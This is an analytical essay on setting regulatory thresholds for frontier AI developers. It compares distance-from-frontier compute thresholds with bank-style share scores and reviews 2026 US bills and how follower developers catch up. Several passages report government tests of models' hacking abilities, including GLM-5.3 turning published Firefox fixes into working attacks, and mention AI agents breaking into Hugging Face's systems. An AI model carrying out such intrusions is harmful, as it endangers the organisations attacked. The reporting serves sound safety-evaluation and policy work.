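Kumar and Manning checked the method on the years 2020 to 2023. Every actual count fell within the 90% interval, and some were very close to the median. The database had 54 models above 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2023, which matched the median. But the method's data came from those same years, and many of the intervals are wide. The actual number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run was also less steady than the forecast for later years, with 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

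Later figures test the method slightly better. It gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted, although Kumar and Manning had set that year's largest model to its estimated size. In April 2025 there were about 30 such models, including two above 10²⁶.

Only the developers have the figures needed for a reliable count for the end of 2026, but the size of the largest models offers a partial check. The median forecast is two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 and none above 10²⁸. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, and extending the trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷. Both estimates are compatible with the forecast. The forecast is also close to Epoch AI's projection, cited by the Center for Data Innovation, of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP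 by 2027.

The medians are probably too low, because the database misses less prominent models. The number of models subject to legal requirements could still be smaller than the forecast, since some are available only in countries such as China, where EU and American rules don't apply.

The forecast also counts models rather than companies, which matters more to a regulator that designates companies, as bank regulators do. Fifteen new models near the frontier could come from fifteen developers or from five that released three each. If the same companies keep releasing new models, the number of developers above a fixed threshold will rise more slowly than the number of models. It could rise faster if the law treats companies that modify other developers' models as developers.

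### Dividing by the largest run

A distance threshold compares a developer's largest training run with the largest run by any developer, while a share score divides a developer's computing power by the sample total. Assume that the size of each of the six developers' largest run is proportional to the developer's computing power, so that the same units can measure both. The table compares the two methods before and after developer A grows from 40 units to 400.

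| Developer | Units at the start | Size relative to A | Share score | Size relative to A after its growth | Share score after A's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% | 8,696 |
| B | 25 | 62.5% | 2,500 | 6.3% | 543 |
| C | 15 | 37.5% | 1,500 | 3.8% | 326 |
| D | 10 | 25% | 1,000 | 2.5% | 217 |
| E | 6 | 15% | 600 | 1.5% | 130 |
| F | 4 | 10% | 400 | 1% | 87 |

A threshold of one tenth of the largest training run initially includes all six developers, though F only narrowly. After A's growth, the threshold rises from 4 units to 40, and only A is above it. The banks' cut-off of 130 points would still include B, C, D and E. When converted to a share score, the one-tenth threshold is always a tenth of A's score, so it rises from 400 points to 870.

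A distance line does not move when developers other than the leader grow. If B grew from 25 units to 39, the other developers' share scores would fall by 12%, but their distance from A would not change. The regulator also needs only two figures to place a developer, the developer's own and the leader's. But a mistake in the leader's figure matters more. If the regulator overestimated A's original 40 units by 10%, the line would rise to 4.4 units and F would fall below it. The same mistake would lower F's share score only from 400 to 385.

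A threshold based on distance from the largest training run also does not limit how many developers a regulator may have to supervise. If 200 developers all had training runs of the same size, all of them would be at the frontier. Under the global bank method, by contrast, no more than 76 firms can score 130 points.

If A went out of business after its growth, the largest run so far would still be 400 units and the line would stay at 40, which none of the remaining developers would reach. With share scores, the total would fall to 60 units and B would score 4,167. A distance rule should therefore ignore old runs, or at least those of developers that no longer exist.

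Publishing a distance threshold is also awkward, because anyone could multiply it by ten to get the size of A's largest run. The Basel Committee, by contrast, can publish sample totals without revealing what any one bank contributed. A regulator could round the threshold, but developers still need to know roughly where it is before they begin training.

Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the line for three months at a time. The rule would apply to any model trained in that period that was at least a tenth as large as the largest model at the start of the period. At the recent rate of growth, the largest runs would become about 1.5 times as large in three months, so the line would never be badly out of date. But after A's growth, B would still have duties for its existing 25-unit model and none for a new 25-unit model, even though the new one would probably be better.

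### Whether to release the other five

Kumar and Manning note that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risks come from its absolute amount of training compute or its position relative to the frontier. There is a reasonable case for relative position. Nobody can fully predict what a model larger than any before it will be able to do, so the largest models need the most investigation. By the time a model has fallen well behind, researchers have had a chance to study others like it, and defenders to prepare. If anyone can use A's new model, B's weaker one may also add little to what an attacker could already do.

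If growth is steady, the width of the band determines how long this adjustment can take. Today's largest model would leave a band half an order of magnitude wide in less than nine months, a band one order wide in 17 months, and a band one and a half orders wide in about 26 months. A regulator that set the width would in effect be deciding how long society needs to get used to a new level of capability.

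A's sudden growth leaves no time for any of this. B had the second-largest model in the world and was under supervision until the day A overtook it. It would then be free of supervision overnight, although nobody had learned anything new about its model or strengthened any defences against it. Attackers would also still have a reason to use B's model if A kept its new one to itself or guarded it well. Ending B's supervision at that point would be a mistake, which the regulator could avoid by keeping each developer on the list for a minimum period, or until tests showed that its models were no longer a serious danger.

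Distance from the frontier has little bearing on dependence harm. A hospital that relies on B's models doesn't become less reliant on them because A has trained a larger one.

A distance threshold therefore seems better suited to a duty to investigate unfamiliar capabilities before release, which can reasonably follow the frontier, than to a duty to protect a model from thieves. The duty to protect a model should last as long as a thief could do serious damage with it, and that requires an absolute threshold.

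### The dispute in 2026

The Center for Data Innovation wants legal definitions to change as the frontier moves. The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 executive order, and no model on the market reached it until Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will be above the threshold by 2030, which the Center considers far more than the government intended. The Center also argues that compute is becoming a worse measure, partly because developers can get the same capabilities from less training and partly because newer models use much of their computing power to answer questions.

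The Center's remedy is to define the category by dangerous capabilities instead of distance from the largest run. It wants Congress to assign the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The Center also wants the category to stay relatively small, which could conflict with defining it by capabilities. If tests showed that 200 models could help someone cause mass casualties, the definition would have to include all 200, but if most were harmless, the category would stay small without having to follow the frontier.

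David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a much lower threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal safety bill in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks asked in a post whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers. EconoTimes reports that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the training compute of the leading models.

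Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier, but compute is only part of Anthropic's proposed test. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the draft puts the company's earlier policy framework into legislative language. Under that framework, a company meets the test only if it also has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), counts five companies that meet the test: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

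On those terms, a small startup wouldn't be included, however much compute it used. Sacks's "eventually" is still partly right, because fixed dollar amounts also go out of date, and more companies will pass $500 million as the industry grows. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would also help only temporarily. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training run would use 100 times that much compute in less than three years.

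Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects instead that the draft is too weak, because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

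### The three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress or in draft would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's threshold would remain in force alongside any federal one.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, has the clearest connection to the existing thresholds. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, it contains the core of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft used California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but covered even the smaller category of developers only if they had a minimum revenue. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* notes that Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with over $3 billion in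 funding but no revenue, could therefore train a model above the threshold without telling anyone. The research-spending test in Anthropic's framework would cover such a laboratory once it spent more than $1 billion a year.

The FRONTIER Act's duties vary with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. In November Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

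Senator Adam Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December, says his MONITOR Act is aimed at "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing system, in which developers of advanced models need approval before release. The choice of threshold is especially important under licensing because it determines which models need permission. If the threshold were set by distance from the largest training run, one developer's next run could determine whether another needed a licence.

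The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test frontier models before the companies use or release them. That is feasible for a handful of developers but would be much harder if the law covered every company with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft would also let CAISI require limits on the growth of developers' capabilities or of the resources they put into frontier models. If CAISI used this power to slow the growth of training runs, fixed thresholds would go out of date more slowly.

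Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At their recent rate, the largest training runs would grow about elevenfold in that time. A compute threshold set at the size of the largest run on the day the bill became law would be less than a tenth of the largest run when most of the duties began.

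## What new entrants do to everyone else's score

Suppose a seventh developer, G, joins the six with 25 units of computing power. The total rises from 100 to 125, so A's score falls from 4,000 to 3,200 and F's from 400 to 320, although neither has changed. G scores 2,000, and the other six give up those points in proportion to their old scores:

new score = old score × (1 − entrant's share of the new total)

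G has a fifth of the new total, so every other developer loses a fifth of its score. A loses 800 points and F only 80, but smaller developers are more likely to fall below a cut-off. E drops from 600 points to 480, so it would leave the list if the regulator designates developers with at least 5% of the total (500 points). At the banks' cut-off of 130 points, F would stay on the list until entrants had added about 208 units, whether those came from one large developer or 52 developers of F's size.

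Under the banking calendar, E's duties would end in November and G's would begin about 13 months later, so the regulator would supervise neither in between.

A new bank affects the other banks' scores much less. Figures from Libertucci and colleagues imply that banks below the cut-off score a little under 60 on average, so a newcomer with that score would lower the others by about 0.6%. The effect is usually smaller, because the sample has about 75 places and the newcomer tends to replace another bank.

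### Three ways to enter

G could have obtained its 25 units by winning customers from the other developers and taking over the computing power they no longer needed. It could also have built new data centres, which would enlarge the sector. Or it could have existed for years before the regulator started counting it.

| What happened | Total | A's score | F's score | G's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
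| Before G | 100 | 4,000 | 400 | – |
| G takes a quarter of every developer's units | 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 2,500 |
| G takes 25 units from A alone | 100 | 1,500 | 400 | 2,500 |
| G adds 25 new units | 125 | 3,200 | 320 | 2,000 |
| The regulator had overlooked G's 25 units | 125 | 3,200 | 320 | 2,000 |

The last two rows are identical but mean different things. If G is new, A's share of the sector has really fallen. If the regulator had overlooked G, A's true score was already 3,200 and this year's change is only a correction. To tell the two apart, the regulator needs G's figures for earlier years. If G had 5 units a year ago, for example, A's correct score then was 3,810, so most of its fall is real.

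A bank that enters the sample may already have been in business for years. Smaller banks outside the main sample also report to the Basel Committee, but their figures don't count toward the totals until they join the main sample.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the five largest American developers so far, mainly because its researchers know the American industry better. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If Chinese developers used all of it and Epoch AI added them to the sample, the five American scores would each fall by 14%, taking OpenAI's from 2,845 to 2,446. The real effect would probably be smaller, since Chinese companies also use their chips for other purposes.

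### How the bank totals shifted between 2013 and 2022

The bank sample changed more over ten years than its stable list of G-SIBs suggests. Libertucci and colleagues divide the sample into Europe, the Americas and the rest of the world (Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and, until 2021, Russia) and average each region's share over all the indicators.

| Region | Share of the totals, 2013 | Share of the totals, 2022 |
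|---|---|---|
| Europe | 47% | 35% |
| Americas | About a third | About a third |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 32% |

European banks' figures grew by 3% on average, while those of banks in the rest of the world grew by 141%. If all of a European bank's figures grew by 3% and every sample total grew by 42%, the average increase, the bank would lose 27% of its score. A score of 170 would fall to 123, below the cut-off, even though the bank had not reduced any of its business.

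The list changed slightly in the same direction. Two Chinese and two Canadian banks joined it during the decade, while BBVA of Spain and UniCredit of Italy left.

Exchange rates explain only part of the shift, since the regions' growth rates rank in the same order with exchange rates fixed at their 2013 values. Economic growth also explains part of it. The European countries' share of world GDP fell by about a sixth, from 22.9% to 18.9%, while their banks' share of the totals fell by a quarter.

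### Separating new banks from other changes

The rest of the world gained share partly because more of its banks entered the sample and partly because banks already in it grew. To see what moves the totals, Libertucci and colleagues split each change into four parts:

1. **Sample changes:** the figures of banks that joined, less those of banks that left.
2. **Exchange rates:** the effect of converting the same amounts into euros at new rates.
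3. **Method changes:** the effect of new definitions, such as counting banks' insurance subsidiaries.
4. **Business growth:** changes in the activities of the banks in the sample.

Suppose the sample starts with six developers and a total of 100 units, and the total then rises to 140. G joins and brings 25 units, the original six build 10 more, and the regulator adds 5 by starting to count the computing power that cloud companies use to run the developers' models. Of the 40% increase, 25 percentage points come from the change in the sample, 10 from business growth and 5 from the change in method.

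The split for banks covers two years.

| Part | End-2020 to end-2021 | End-2021 to end-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample changes | Little effect | Noticeably lowered over-the-counter derivatives and equity trading volume |
| Exchange rates | Added 5.6 percentage points on average | Added about 1.3 points |
| Method changes | Raised nine of the twelve original totals | None |
| Business growth | Raised ten totals, lowered two | Accounted for most of the change |

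The totals rose by 14.9% on average in the first year, mostly because of exchange rates and the new method. Insurance subsidiaries were a large case of the third kind of entry, since the business had existed for years but had not been counted before. A bank without an insurance arm could lose share because its competitors had to report their insurance business.

Sample changes therefore mattered little in most cases, but this is weaker evidence about entry than it appears, because a newcomer counts as a sample change only in the year it joins. All its later growth counts as business growth. If a bank enters in 75th place and then triples in size, it dilutes the other scores considerably, but almost none of that dilution is counted as a sample change. Two years of data also can't show how much of the ten-year regional shift came from newcomers.

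A method change could also have a large effect on AI developers' scores. Epoch AI leaves out the computing power that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. Counting it would raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25% and lower the other four developers' scores by up to 7%.

### How soon a yearly sample would notice a newcomer

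Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, started in 2023. The first 100,000 chips in its Colossus 1 data centre began operating in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 203,000 H100 equivalents by the end of that year, almost as many as Anthropic. Its score among the five American developers would have been about 1,390.

In 2025 xAI's computing power tripled, but the total for the five developers more than quadrupled, so xAI's score fell to 1,004. A regulator going by the scores would have concluded that xAI became less important in the year it trained Grok 4, whose training run is the largest that Epoch AI lists.

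Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, rose even faster in some rankings. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but behind the leading American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that eight months later, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. Both American companies have since released newer models.

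How close a newcomer appears to be to the frontier depends heavily on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, performed like American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. CAISI (2026) used its own wider set and estimated that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months.

The next table applies the banking calendar to three newcomers, on the assumption that each is large enough to be designated.

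| Developer | Event | Year-end figures used | List published | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 1 opens, September 2024 | 2024 | November 2025 | January 2027 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Reflection | Beam, October 2026 | 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 |

The main problem for xAI is delay. The list would have appeared 14 months after Colossus 1 opened and four months after the release of Grok 4. Quarterly figures would have shortened the delay.

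Moonshot's case is harder because its score may never be high. If it used a tenth of the computing power that Chinese companies own, it would score about 160 in a sample with the five American developers, whose average is close to 2,000. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Claude in some tests with far less computing power. A regulator that measured size every week would still rank such a developer near the bottom.

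Reflection, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, would also score low. *OpenAI och Anthropic har fått en ny konkurrent* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the company says its Beam model is comparable to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Reflection rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At the price Google pays SpaceX, that buys about 46,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 75 points based on the total for the end of 2025. SpaceXAI gives up the same amount, so this is entry of the first kind and does not change the other developers' scores.

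Meta shows the opposite pattern. On 12 October 2026 it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which the head of its AI laboratory calls "true frontier models" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). However these models perform in independent tests, Meta already had a score of 1,626 at the end of 2025. A size-based sample would have included it long before its models caught up, and their release did not lower any other developer's score.

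### When a rival makes each failure less damaging

For dependence harm, which users suffer when a developer fails, lower scores after G's entry can be right. Before G arrived, the other five developers would have had to expand by 67% to replace A. With G in the market, the other six would have to expand by 47%. The expansion needed to replace F falls from 4.2% to 3.3%.

The relief is smaller in a sudden outage. If every developer keeps a tenth of its computing power idle, G adds 2.5 idle units to the other five developers' 6. Together they could take over 8.5 of A's 36 busy units, leaving 27.5 undone instead of 30. That is a drop of only 8%, compared with the 20% drop in A's score.

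Even this assumes that users can switch. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers the small difference in quality isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. That price gap looks too large as a general figure, since Axios puts Kimi K3 at 40% cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A lower price gives users a reason to switch, but it doesn't show that switching is easy. A hospital, for example, would still have to connect the new model to its records and test it before relying on it.

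Governments can also prevent a switch. DW reports that in July 2026 President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions. Anthropic excludes Chinese firms. If G's models are unavailable to A's users, A's score for those users should still be 4,000, because G adds to the total without giving them an alternative. A regulator concerned with dependence might therefore need a separate total for each market.

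The rivals must also be able to fail independently. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Reflection and has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reflection's arrival gives customers another company to turn to but little protection against a serious fault at SpaceX's data centres.

### When a rival adds another danger

For capability harm, which comes from misuse or loss of control, dilution lowers existing developers' scores even as the total risk rises. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident is 26% with six developers and 30% with seven. A and F are as dangerous as before, but their scores have fallen by a fifth, and all the scores still add up to 10,000.

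Kimi K3 is a fairly clear example of a newcomer that adds risk without leading the field. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested its cyberattack abilities for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test on 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

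Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public versions have them on. An attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

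An attacker needs only one good model, so one could reasonably object that a seventh of similar or lower ability adds little when six are already available. That would justify a low score for G, but not lower scores for A and F. The objection also assumes that the existing models are as easy to misuse as the new one, which the safeguards make doubtful.

A regulator could prevent the dilution by still scoring the original six against their old total while scoring G against the new one. F would stay at 400, and G would score 2,000. The scores would add up to 12,000, which matters little if the regulator uses them to decide whose models to test.

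## What the spread of capabilities does to the score

If every developer's computing power grows tenfold, F has the 40 units that A had at the start, but F's score stays at 400. Suppose a regulator had set its cut-off at 1,000 points because it wanted strict duties for any developer that could train a model like A's. The cut-off would have covered A, B, C and D before the growth and would cover only those four after it, although E and F could now train such a model too.

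Followers usually reach a capability with less computing power than the first developer needed, so F could catch up with A's original model while keeping its 4 units, and no score would change.

### Why followers need less than the leader spent

As training methods and data improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it halves, 4 units of compute do the work that 8 did before, and researchers call those 8 units the effective compute.

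The older standard estimate was that the requirement fell about threefold a year, but it used data for 2012 to 2023 and covered only the first stage of training. Recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks specifically at followers and finds that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025.

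The table shows how long each follower would need to match A's original 40-unit model if its own computing power stayed the same. The last three columns use the bottom, middle and top of Ho's range.

| Developer | Units | Share score | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25 | 2,500 | 8 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| C | 15 | 1,500 | 17 months | 5 months | 3 months |
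| D | 10 | 1,000 | 24 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| E | 6 | 600 | 33 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| F | 4 | 400 | 40 months | 12 months | 7 months |

The range is this wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models master most tests too quickly for anyone to measure a long trend. The full MIRI post calculates a separate rate for each level of capability, from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Leaving them out lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests, which would exaggerate the reduction in training compute. But even at the bottom of Ho's range, F catches up with A's original model in less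 than three and a half years.

Cheaper chips also lower the cost of training. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. If that continued and the compute requirement fell tenfold a year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $500,000 two years later.

Followers also learn from what leaders publish, or from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can also copy followers, and they now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019.

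### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

A follower can distill a leader's model by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that training a small open model on commercial models' solutions can greatly improve its results on school maths problems, but helps much less on harder ones. The model initially solved under 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training it on questions and correct answers raised that to 3%, while training it on solutions written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised it to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems, the commercial models' solutions brought it to only 12–16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone.

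Ho estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several times, though probably not tenfold. Smaller developers would need roughly a tenfold reduction to close the gap, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A has a similar lead over F, with 40 units of compute to F's 4. With a fourfold saving, F could achieve with 4 units what would otherwise take 16, still well short of A's 40.

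*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation works badly on long tasks, and that leading developers slow down accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Leaders can also keep their best models private. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

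### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys better performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) earlier drew the same distinction for training data.

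Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year and the six developers buy no chips. F's 4 units can now do what 40 did before, which is the access effect. A's 40 units can do what 400 would have done, which is the performance effect. A still has ten times F's effective compute. The result is the same as if all six had increased their compute tenfold, but a regulator that counted chips would miss it, even with a frozen total, because the number of chips hasn't changed.

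The performance effect applies to every developer, so by itself it preserves the leader's advantage without widening it. But some improvements favour leaders. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. One of them, the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement 6-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were tiny, so the paper has to extrapolate a long way to estimate the savings for real models.

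Suppose a year's improvements multiply A's effective compute by 20 and F's by 10. F drops from a tenth of A's level to a twentieth, but it still reaches the 40 units that A had at the start. F may therefore have reached a dangerous level even though A's lead has grown.

The lead can also lose its practical value. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements made little difference and others could catch up. The same could happen with a dangerous task. Once F's model reliably does what an attacker wants, it would be about as dangerous as A's, even if A's is better.

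### How many months behind

The best-measured followers are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, while closed models are available only through their developers. Epoch AI compared the two on an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with.

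In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had mostly found gaps of six to ten months. The table adds newer results listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and two comparisons of Chinese and American models.

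| Comparison | Lag | Period or model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
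| Chinese behind American, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American, general ability | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI |

Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier differ by months depending on the tests used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 3.4 months behind on one popular index, while CAISI found it similar overall to a model from December 2025. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The shorter estimates are therefore probably too low. They also leave out models that the leading developers have built but not released.

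Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the view that the gap between the US and China has effectively closed, because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trailed by 8 points, or about 5% of the leading score. But the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress.

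All the average lags are shorter than the 11 months that bank regulators take to publish a list. If an AI regulator worked at that speed, by the time it named A on the basis of year-end figures, anyone could probably download a model about as good as A's was at year-end. Not everyone who used it would need a data centre, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The owner of such a card has a share score of practically zero.

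### Whether an old capability is still dangerous

The case for a fixed danger line is that the damage a model can do depends on the model and its target, not on how it compares with other models. If a model can break into a hospital's network and shut it down, a better model somewhere else doesn't protect the hospital. The regulator should therefore decide which capabilities are dangerous and impose duties on every developer whose models have them, however many developers that includes.

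A follower may be more dangerous than the leader was at the same level of capability. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and improve the safeguards. According to AISI, an open-weight developer permanently loses these options on release, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Followers are also cheaper to use. In a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at an estimated cost of $46 compared with about $85.

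The reply is that leaders meet new dangers first, so everyone else has time to prepare. This argument also supports distance thresholds. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. If those defenders prepare in time, F's score of 400 is about right. Pilz, Heim and Brown partly agree. They think oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, but they also want governments to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities.

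The reply works only where defenders need less time than followers, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported a case where they needed more. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Because the published fixes revealed the weaknesses, the model could get ahead of the update despite being months behind the frontier.

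Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic quoted there objects that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Better tests could settle much of this. On the day a model like Kimi K3 is released, testers could run it against real companies' software, with whatever fixes the companies have installed by then. If it failed where the leader's model had succeeded months before, defences would have kept up. The existing simulations cannot show this because they contain planted weaknesses. Records of real attacks would also help. If attacks of a certain kind increase when the followers' models come out, rather than when the leader's does, the preparation time was too short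 or nobody used it.

In biology, such records would exist only after a disaster. A regulator could instead compare the lag with the time needed to develop and distribute a countermeasure. A new vaccine that took two years would arrive well after followers eight months behind had caught up. In fields like this, the fixed line is better justified until somebody can show that protection is already in place.

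### Scoring developers by what their models can do

A regulator that worries about capabilities could test them directly instead of inferring them from computing power. This would avoid underrating a developer like Moonshot, whose models are much better than you would expect from its share of computing power. But converting the test results into shares would produce meaningless numbers.

CAISI's scoring method shows why. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. The scale has no natural zero, so subtracting 700 from every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions the same but greatly change the shares. In the table, the whole sample is four models that CAISI tested.

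| Model | CAISI's score | Share score | Share score after subtracting 700 | Share score based on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 3,309 | 5,556 | 7,253 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 2,623 | 2,966 | 1,729 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 2,101 | 992 | 580 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 1,967 | 486 | 438 |

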